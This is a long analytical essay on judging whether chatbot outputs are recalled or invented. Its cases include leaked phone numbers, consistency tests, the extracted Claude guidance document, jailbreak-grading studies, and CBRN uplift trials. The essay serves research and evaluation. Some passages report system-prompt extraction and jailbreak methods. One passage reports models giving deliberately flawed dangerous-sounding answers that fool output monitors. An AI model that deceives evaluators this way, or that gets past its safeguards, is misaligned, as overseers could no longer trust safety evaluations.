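Cases like Fernando's had been reported before. In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* on people who had been receiving calls meant for others. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) mentions one of them, a software developer in Israel who began to get customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. As in Spain, the callers wanted a business and reached a private individual. Such answers are wrong about the business whether the model recalled the digits or guessed them, so somebody picking up is no evidence that the model had a record of that person.

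Guo's article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. They are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others, according to *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab. This is a different kind of exposure because the user names the target, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence of recall or retrieval if the prompt contains no cue.

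In Novak's own test for Gizmodo, ChatGPT gave his old phone number. When he asked for his address, it gave an old one that was in the same public-records PDF as the number. He then asked for another number for Matt Novak in California and got that of a different man with the same name. ChatGPT seems to have been searching the web throughout, so it probably copied the other man's number correctly but attached it to the wrong person. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give Novak's phone number, but their refusals don't show whether any of them had it stored.

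Gemini did answer the reverse question. When Novak typed in a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him. Nobody can work out a name from ten digits alone, so this would be clear evidence that Gemini had either stored the number or looked it up, provided Novak's name wasn't already in the prompt. But Novak had also been asking Gemini for Matt Novak's phone number. If he asked both questions in the same conversation, his name was in the prompt and would have been the obvious guess.

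Sometimes a false number is on the web because someone planted it. Rueda (2026) describes in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* how scammers fill web pages with false contact numbers for banks and airlines and wait for automatic summaries to repeat them. Rueda quotes Petrini, who says that Google's AI summaries have shown fake customer-service numbers that scammers had placed online.

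A summary that repeats a false phone number from a scammer's page has copied its source accurately. If a developer includes the page in its training data, a later model could also recall the number without a search. In both cases, checking the number against the web would be misleading, because the match would be the scammer's own page. A customer who searches for the number may also find that page and take it as confirmation.

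## What consistency and confidence reveal about an output's origin

People often can't check a chatbot's answer against a reliable outside source, so they repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. They expect recalled text, unlike invented text, to recur, so they conclude that an unchanged answer was recalled.

That conclusion assumes that invented text varies. If a model can invent the same thing every time, a stable answer may be an invention. The conclusion that a changing answer was invented assumes instead that recalled text recurs. This assumption is doubtful too, since the memorized passage that Hayes and colleagues studied appeared in only about one in six samples.

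When someone repeats a question, greedy decoding, a web search or text in the prompt can each make the same answer recur, whether or not the model has memorized it. A useful test therefore needs sampling, no search, and a new conversation each time so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

### Measuring agreement between answers

In 2024, Dong and colleagues turned the inference into a score with CDD, a method for detecting test questions that have leaked into a model's training data. CDD generates one answer with greedy decoding and 50 more by sampling. The score is the share of samples that nearly match the greedy answer, which for a 100-token answer means at most five token changes.

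*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on small Pythia models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems and other tasks. When fine-tuning adjusted only about 0.2% of the largest model's weights, CDD did no better than guessing, even for problems repeated ten times in the training set. The model had learned the style of the solutions but wrote a different one each time. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, CDD classified 96% of the mathematics problems correctly. Even then, on average, only about a third of the samples for the repeated problems were close to the greedy answer, compared with almost none for unseen problems.

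Sela treats CDD's dependence on memorization as a flaw. It is one in a membership test, but it is closer to an advantage for judging an output's origin, because the score rose when the model had memorized the wording and not when it had merely trained on it. Invented solutions varied in these experiments, but the models had at most 410 million weights and were not chatbots, and a worked solution leaves much more room for variation than a name or a date.

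CDD compares wording, so it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log p(c).

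Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, seven answers with one meaning and three with another give 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. For longer texts, such as biographies, the method splits the text into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues say the method isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

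Later tests show how much this exclusion matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reached an AUC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. The paper concludes that semantic entropy detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. A model may well have recalled a misconception from many web pages, so low entropy could correctly point to recall even when the answer is false.

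*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same in all 15 samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer other errors, but these consistent errors did not become rarer. Semantic entropy detected them with AUCs of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The trend with model size is more informative than these low AUCs, which follow almost from the definition because samples that all agree have an entropy of about zero. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of the consistent errors open, so some may be recalled misconceptions and others stable inventions.

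### Detectors that read the whole distribution

Sampling gives only a rough picture of a model's probabilities, and even the exact probability of each chosen token doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. If a token has a probability of 0.5, the other half may belong to one other token or be spread over thousands. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOS-Net, a detector that can distinguish these cases. At each position, it reads the 1,000 highest probabilities and the probability and rank of the token that appears. A small neural network learns from labeled examples which patterns matter.

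The team trained LOS-Net separately for two tasks. One version predicts whether a model's answer is correct. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 across three sets of questions and two models, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. The other version predicts whether a given text was in the training data. Its AUC on book excerpts was between 0.89 and 0.96, but the excerpts that weren't in the training data all came from books released after 2023, so the difference in dates may have inflated the result.

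Neither version of LOS-Net was trained to separate recall from fabrication. The correctness detector treats a lucky guess as correct and a memorized misconception as incorrect, and the second task doesn't involve the model's own output. The correctness detector also needs labeled examples from the model and subject it will be used on. Without further training, it did not beat simpler probability scores on new models and subjects. Limited access to the model's probabilities is less of an obstacle, because on one set of questions LOS-Net did nearly as well with only the ten highest probabilities at each position.

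### The recovered Claude text

In late 2025, repeating a request helped a user named Richard Weiss recognize a genuine document. Weiss had asked Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, the instructions a company places before a conversation. According to his account, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), some responses mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that Claude models tended to make up parts of their system messages, but ten regenerations of the response differed only by one dropped parenthetical. According to Gizmodo, Weiss then asked for the section itself and received an 11,000-word guide to how Claude should behave.

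Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said that the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Anthropic thus vouched for the text as a whole but not for any particular sentence. In January 2026 the company published a much longer document, which it calls Claude's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. The constitution can't be used to check the recovered text word for word, because Askell had said in December that the underlying document was still changing.

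The text's near-exact repetition was informative because the text was long. If a model gives each token in a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce that exact passage only about once in 23,000 attempts. The tokens in a long text that recurs almost word for word must have had probabilities close to 1 throughout, which is very unusual for newly composed prose. This assumes that the software was sampling, and the dropped parenthetical suggests that the output could vary.

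Repetition alone could not have shown that the text came from training, because Claude would have repeated a real system message just as faithfully. Confirmation came from Askell, who stated that Anthropic had used the document in training.

### Inventions that stay the same

A model can repeat a short answer without having any record of a real person or event. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers to write a story, running five simple prompts 1,000 times each on each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% mentioned a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias. The name was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. If the models kept answering "Elias" when asked for a lighthouse keeper's name, that would not show that they had a record of such a man.

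One of the four models, from the OLMo 3 family, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the pattern. The name was rare in the web text, and fewer than 4% of the stories used in post-training contained any of the 11 most typical words, which include "Elias" and "lighthouse". They conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the pattern. They speculate that post-training makes models prefer inoffensive stories, but did not test this.

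Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found similar repetition in 20 models and four languages. If a name occurs c times among N characters, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is

Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all names. This averaged 7.3% with ordinary prompts. When a prompt listed names to avoid, the models settled on new favorites. A favored but invented phone number might behave in the same way, in which case blocking it could send the calls to someone else.

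The lighthouse stories also show that models from different companies can invent the same detail. Gemini and ChatGPT both giving the Spanish engineer's number is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the number had a real source. But two models are much more likely to arrive independently at the same common first name than at the same nine digits, and agreement between models is still some evidence. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made a consistent error led a Llama model to make the same error consistently.

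Chat training is one reason a model repeats the same answer. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, and for 40% of the questions all ten had the same meaning. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0% before chat training and 28.5% after it, so much of the consistency came from chat training and not from memorized web text. The effect varies widely, and two other chat models had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. The measured rate also depends on how strictly the software groups answers by meaning, since a looser grouping raised the 40% to 79%.

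A stable answer is weaker evidence of recall when fabrications are often stable too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of recalled answers and 5% of fabricated ones stay the same over ten samples. A stable answer then multiplies the odds of recall by 16. If chat training makes 40% of fabrications stable, a stable answer only doubles the odds.

### Hallucinations that a model has memorized

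A model can also memorize its own fabrications. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a common form of post-training, a model attempts a question several times, and the training makes the attempts with a correct final answer more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning of those attempts. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after suggesting that the mountain is in Arizona.

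Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models this way and extracted false statements from successful attempts. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the model chose it before and after the relevant training step. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning.

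The statement about Arizona is a fabrication when it first appears, but once training has encoded it in the weights, repeating it is recall in the sense used here, even though no person wrote the text. An investigator could correctly conclude that the model had memorized the statement and still be wrong to look for a leaked document. A search of the web pages and books in the training data might find nothing, because the statement first arose during training.

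The measured effect is modest, and choosing an option from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal don't claim that the models would state these falsehoods in ordinary answers. But they found that the probability of generating the false statements also rose after the training step, so the effect isn't limited to the multiple-choice format.

### Why high confidence can't settle the question

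Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, even under ideal conditions, a well-trained model with limited memory does not reserve its highest confidence for what it has stored. They consider a vast set of plausible claims, of which a small random selection are facts, such as the ID numbers an office has issued among all possible 13-digit numbers. No pattern distinguishes the facts, the training data contains no errors, and every other claim counts as false. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and the penalty grows as its confidence in a fact falls or its confidence in a non-fact rises.

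The best use of limited memory turns out to be lopsided. Every fact gets the same high confidence, and most non-facts get zero. But a certain share of the non-facts, q, gets exactly the same high confidence as the facts. The share depends only on how much memory the model devotes to each fact:

bits of memory per fact = log₂(1/q), so q = 1/2^bits.

With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. If the model has stored 10,000 of the 13-digit numbers, it assigns the same confidence to nearly ten billion others. For a question with a thousand plausible answers, it assigns about one false answer as much confidence as the true one.

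The reason is roughly that storing a short summary of each fact takes less memory than storing the whole fact, and some non-facts happen to match one of these summaries. Spreading moderate confidence over many claims would use the memory less efficiently. No confidence threshold can remove the errors, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts non-facts with the same score. Guo and Li prove a related limit for every yes-or-no rule based on the model, including those with several rounds of checking. For a given amount of memory, a rule that accepts fewer non-facts must reject more facts.

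The facts in the theorem are exactly what the model was trained on, so the theorem is as much about separating stored claims from unstored ones as about separating true claims from false ones. Experiments roughly match the theorem. A small network trained on 15,145 random strings gave some unseen strings the same high scores as the stored ones. When Guo and Li fine-tuned the larger Qwen3.5-2B on random ID numbers or real book numbers, the model's scores came within 14–22% of the theoretical optimum.

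Unlike the model in this setting, a chatbot doesn't use its memory optimally, and it writes answers instead of grading a list of claims. Many real facts also follow patterns. The theorem therefore doesn't give an error rate for any real product. It applies best to arbitrary details such as phone numbers and ID numbers, where certainty would be most useful as a sign of recall. Searching the training data avoids the limit because it uses information from outside the model.

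### Asking the model for its source

In the Claude case, the model reproduced the recovered text quite faithfully but was wrong about its source. It presented the text as part of its system message, although Anthropic had used the text in training.

Such mistakes are unsurprising, because models keep no general record of which documents a sentence draws on. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) makes this point and adds that models frequently invent references when users ask for them. A reference is useful evidence only once someone has confirmed that the document exists and contains the text.

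A model's claim to remember something could still be informative if it depended on whether a stored record exists. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies a similar condition to models' statements about their own consciousness, counting a report as evidence only if it refers to the state in question and that state helped cause it. After chat training, the models' reports changed with the framing of the question and showed no dependence on the model's state. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them. Both papers study self-description in general, so they give reason to doubt a model's claim to remember but don't settle whether it can recognize its own recall.

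Models can judge, to some extent, whether their answers are correct. One method asks a model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "True" as a score. This score had an average AUC of 0.70 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, and between 0.53 and 0.75 on Tan and colleagues' consistent errors. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the question of origin because it tests whether models can tell words they generated from words that someone else supplied. But the model can reread both kinds of word in the conversation, and it can't reread its training data in the same way.

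No one seems to have published a test of whether models say "I remember this from my training data" more often about memorized text than about comparable text they have never seen. Until someone shows such a difference, the statement is at most a hint about where to search.

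## Whether a harmful answer is correct

A recalled procedure may repeat a mistake from a web page, and a newly composed one may work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, describes an OpenAI model that wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot. The technique is well known, so the model may have recalled parts of the protocol. GPT-5 went further from known methods when OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had it improve a harmless cloning protocol over several rounds of real experiments. It introduced a mechanism that OpenAI calls novel.

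### Answers that only look harmful

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report how often jailbreaks succeed, and they mostly use software to grade the answers because there are thousands of them. The simplest graders count any answer that doesn't begin with a standard refusal as a success. Others use a toxicity classifier or a second language model to judge the answer. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that an answer can be toxic without addressing the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

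Language models used as judges often score an answer by its form. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that one judge gave an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1 to answers that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped, even though it was instructed to treat such answers as harmless. People are much stricter. One dataset that Mu used contains 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini did not refuse, and human labelers marked only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks.

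*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that many reported jailbreaks are really hallucinations. The paper uses "hallucination" broadly, for answers that argue against the request, wander off topic, make no sense or get the facts wrong. Its system, BabyBLUE, starts with answers that the existing HarmBench classifier has marked as harmful. It checks whether the text is coherent and relevant, runs any code in an isolated environment, and compares technical claims with reference notes from human experts.

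To test BabyBLUE, experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 of them harmful. HarmBench had flagged 70 of the harmful answers and 40 of the 110 harmless ones, while BabyBLUE flagged 68 of the harmful answers and 11 of the harmless ones. Half of the 200 answers came from a dataset that the BabyBLUE team had built around subjects where errors are hard to detect, so HarmBench's false-positive rate may be lower on ordinary material. Where no expert notes existed, BabyBLUE relied on what a language model had learned in training, which could include the same mistake as the answer.

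### The jailbreak tax

The accuracy of jailbroken models on dangerous subjects is hard to measure because few people can grade the answers and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers that models normally answer, mainly mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions. They made models refuse these questions by giving some a standing instruction to refuse the subject, training others further on refusals, and, for one model, rewording the mathematics problems to mention forbidden subjects. They then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions.

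The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

Accuracy when jailbroken counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging jailbreak, the tax was 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were right. The highest tax in any of the experiments was 92%.

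Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the models had not lost the ability to answer when they learned to refuse. How often a jailbreak produced an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the reworded problems because of its own safety training, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues measured this fall against accuracy on problems reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions, to rule out strange wording alone as the cause. The loss of accuracy was not consistently smaller for larger Llama models or greater for harder problems.

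A later test on stronger models found a much smaller loss. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The strongest jailbreak tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

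The loss also tended to be larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that needed the most. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. If the pattern holds, a strong jailbroken model is more reliable about facts it can recall than about procedures it has to work out.

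Zhu and colleagues computed accuracy over all the questions, so any that the model failed to answer add to the loss of accuracy, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left those out. Zhu and colleagues also tested only one company's models, and multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses. Both studies assume that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. Still, the newer results are a good reason not to count on a jailbroken model being wrong, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe.

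A model that gives a wrong answer to a harmful request may still have memorized the correct procedure. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it useless, even when they have the option of refusing. More capable models did this more convincingly. These answers fooled every monitor in the study that looked only at the output, but the researchers could reliably detect them from the model's internal activity.

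### From non-refusal to operational success

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of meanings for a successful jailbreak. Non-refusal, at one end, means that the model answers at all, which breaks the developer's policy even if every word of the answer is wrong. Operational success, at the other end, means that the answer is correct and complete enough for someone to carry out.

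Their own method, SEAV, tests for operational success. An answer must meet four conditions:

- It is relevant to the harmful request.
- Its claims are factually correct.
- Its steps come in an order that works.
- It is complete enough to use.

The third condition matters because many of these answers are procedures. In a sample of 807 answers from five public datasets, about 40% consisted of ordered steps.

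SEAV uses a language model to split an answer into steps and search the web for evidence on each one. The model then identifies which steps depend on others and checks their order. Finally, it scores the answer from 0 to 1 for how well someone could follow it, and a score above 0.25 counts as success.

Wu and colleagues compared SEAV with five other graders on two datasets. One contains 154 answers from the research on strategic dishonesty, all of which should be wrong. The other contains 137 harmless procedures from wikiHow, each in its original order, in another order that works, and in an order that puts a step before one it depends on. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, while JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

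| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Procedures accepted in original order | Of these, rejected in another working order | Of these, rejected in a broken order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 57.8% | 64 of 137 | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Language model with web search | 57.1% | 60 of 137 | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 136 of 137 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 76 of 137 | 10.5% | 15.8% |
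| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 77 of 137 | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 136 of 137 | 9.6% | 61.0% |

SEAV accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it still accepted more than two in five. Some of those answers may have been correct, since Wu and colleagues didn't check them individually. The result also depends heavily on the judging model. When they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5, SEAV accepted only 18.2% of the same answers. Adding web search to a grader made almost no difference on this dataset. It did help the plain language model with the order of steps, and that grader rejected more of the broken procedures than SEAV did, but it had already accepted fewer than half of the working ones.

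The team then used SEAV to regrade 245 answers that four public datasets had labeled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 58 of them, or 24%. The share ranged from none of the 77 answers in one dataset to 26 of 51 in another. Wu and colleagues call these disagreements rather than proven errors, because nobody independently determined which labels were right.

Agreement with human labels turns out to be a poor guide to whether a grader notices wrong answers. On 262 answers with human labels, SEAV was right 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0%, although StrongREJECT had accepted nearly all of the deliberately flawed answers. Mu compared six graders on two human-labeled datasets and ranked JADES first, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Yet JADES accepted 79.2% of the flawed answers in Wu and colleagues' test. The likely explanation is that most failures in the human-labeled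 datasets are refusals or obviously inadequate answers, and that the people who labeled them could have missed subtle technical errors too. (One of Mu's datasets also comes from the team that created JADES.)

SEAV is weakest at judging completeness, because it mostly checks what an answer contains and not what it leaves out. In a follow-up audit of answers from three datasets, only about 60% had enough detail to be useful. Vague steps such as "tighten until secure" could pass. SEAV also checks one answer at a time, so it can't detect a working procedure pieced together from several incomplete answers.

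### Comparing an answer with a reference

Another way to judge completeness is to list in advance what a full answer must contain. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Songyang Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader such a list for each request. The grader works through four checks in order and places each answer in one of five categories: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. An answer is unhelpful if it stays on topic but lacks usable detail, and incorrect if it has the detail but gets important facts wrong.

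The team tested the method on 200 harmful requests, four models and five jailbreaks. Five graduate students also judged the answers, with a majority vote where they disagreed. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak, the share of attempts that each grader counted as successful was:

| Grader | Attempts counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 38.6% |
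| HarmBench | 35.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| New method without the reference | 18.5% |
| New method with the reference | 9.7% |
| Graduate students | 11.1% |

In the most extreme case, the search for refusal phrases counted 94% of attempts as successful and the students counted 2%. The reference accounts for much of the new method's advantage, since the share of successes nearly doubled without it. But matching the students' overall rate doesn't prove that the method and the students counted the same answers as successful.

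Most failures in this study were unhelpful answers, and only a small part were incorrect. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the answers SEAV rejected had factual errors or faulty procedures. The two results are compatible because SEAV regraded answers that had already been counted as successes, which excludes most of the empty ones. Songyang Liu and colleagues also check for detail before correctness, so they count an answer that is both vague and wrong as unhelpful.

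Their method also judges correctness against references that GPT-3.5 wrote. If a reference contains an error, the grader may accept a wrong answer that repeats the error and reject a correct one. The tested models were also old, the newest being GPT-4o mini. Stronger models probably give fewer empty answers, and the quality of the reference matters more when an answer isn't empty.

### Looking up citations, credentials and technical claims

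Outputs that cite sources can be checked more directly. Software can search a library catalogue for a citation in seconds, at almost no cost, though someone still has to read the work it finds. A missing entry is good evidence that the model invented a journal article, but much weaker evidence that it invented an internal report, which may not be in any catalogue.

The organization that issued a password or access key can check the string against its own records. Outsiders could usually find out only by trying to log in, which they may not do without the owner's permission. The right length and prefix are weak evidence, because an invented string can have them too. A key that fails today may have worked until its owner canceled it.

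Checking technical procedures takes more work. SEAV uses about eight calls to a language model and five web searches per answer. For 1,000 answers, this costs about $200 and takes nine hours if the software handles them one at a time.

Checking answers with a web search also tends to favor recalled answers over composed ones. If a model recalls a mistake from a web page, the search may find the same page and confirm the mistake, as it would with a false phone number planted by scammers. A new procedure that the model composes may work but remain unverified because no page supports it. Wu and colleagues' experiments don't measure how often either happens.

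### Expert grading

Specialists can assess a procedure that no web page describes, but their time is expensive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, shows the scale of the effort. It measured uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with public tools alone. The organizers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, none of them experts. The participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a model Amazon had not yet released or an ordinary search engine.

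Sixty-seven experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Two technical experts and two experts on the operations of terrorists and criminals rated each plan. If two scores were at least three points apart on an 11-point scale, another expert joined in. With about 700 plans, this required at least 2,800 ratings.

The experts found expert-level instruction in 19% to 69% of the plans that involved the model, depending on the field. But the model improved the plans enough to meet the study's criteria for material uplift in only one of the four fields. Even accurate, expert-level instructions may add little to what people can find without a model. Amazon added safeguards for the field that met the criteria, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test.

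Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are predictions. Gupta and colleagues regard this as unavoidable in research on such weapons. Smaller studies have the same limitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by Beam's developer Reflection, describes a study in which a few novices each used one of two models to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a working protocol should have. Reflection says the results are not statistically significant and don't show whether the protocols would work in practice.

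### Laboratory studies

The most reliable way to find out whether a procedure works is to carry it out. For hazardous subjects, researchers use safer tasks that call for similar skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of these tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use leading language models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The trial's 39 four-hour sessions took up to 24,000 hours of the participants' time.

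Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

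Part of the problem was that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. The trial measured how well a person and a model performed together, so its results can't separate the effects of these errors from those of clumsy technique or badly phrased questions. A novice can fail with correct instructions, and an experienced biologist might notice a wrong material and replace it.

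Computer-based tests give a very different impression. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the trial began. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate on these tasks than those with only the internet. Written tests are cheaper and can cover far more questions, but they don't test the manual skill or the weeks of troubleshooting that laboratory work requires.

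The laboratory result also reflects the models of mid-2025. The same review cites a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through a procedure comparable to the one the trial's tasks represented. Manual skill may also matter less in future, since a robot like the one in *ABC-Bench* can do some of the handling. A robot could then succeed with a written protocol that a novice fails to carry out.

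## How bounty rules, laws and incident reports treat the two

A company that runs a bug bounty program pays outsiders to find flaws in its products and report them privately. It has to tell these people which chatbot outputs count as flaws, so bounty rules are among the few public documents that separate leaked content from invented content. Many AI companies have no such rules. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18% mentioned AI risks. Hallucination was in scope just 17% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 90% for model extraction. (Model extraction usually means copying the model itself, so the last figure doesn't show how vendors treat leaked training data.)

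### Three bounty programs

The criteria that Google (2023) first issued for reports about its AI products drew the sharpest line between recall and fabrication. In early 2025, under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an attack that reconstructed training examples word for word qualified if it leaked sensitive, non-public information. Reconstructing public or harmless text did not qualify, and neither did hallucinations or factual errors in a user's own session. Google also excluded output that appeared to be under copyright, which it handled through a separate channel.

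A secret therefore qualified only if it was both recalled from training data and sensitive. If a model had composed someone's real password by chance, the output would have fitted neither rule, because it reconstructed no training example and the password was not wrong. The rules also described training-data extraction as "also called membership inference", although the two are different.

Google set rewards of $100 to $13,337 based on the probability and impact of an attack. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what an attacker needed in advance and whether the victim was likely to notice. Google did not list the strength of the evidence for recall as a factor in the amount once a report qualified.

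Google replaced these rules in October 2025. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced that AI issues had moved to a new program and that users should report content concerns through each product's feedback function. The new categories include leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval. Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of such leaks in its main products and up to $10,000 in minor ones, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A recalled private record might fit this category, but neither SecurityWeek nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists training-data extraction by name. Hallucinations remain outside the program, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

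According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new program also requires people to verify their findings before reporting them. The more sensitive a recalled secret is, the harder it is for an outsider to show that the model didn't invent it. The earlier rules told researchers to target only their own accounts and never try to access anyone else's data, so a person who got a plausible password from Gemini could not have tried it. Finding the password on a public web page would confirm it, but the password would then be public information.

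In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty program for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Its list covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but doesn't mention training-data extraction or hallucinations. Other findings may earn a reward case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A memorized record could meet the second condition because a developer can filter it or remove it from the next model's training data, whereas a general tendency to invent phone numbers has no such discrete fix.

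A separate OpenAI policy covers CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known security flaws. It excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks and directs people to other channels for reporting them.

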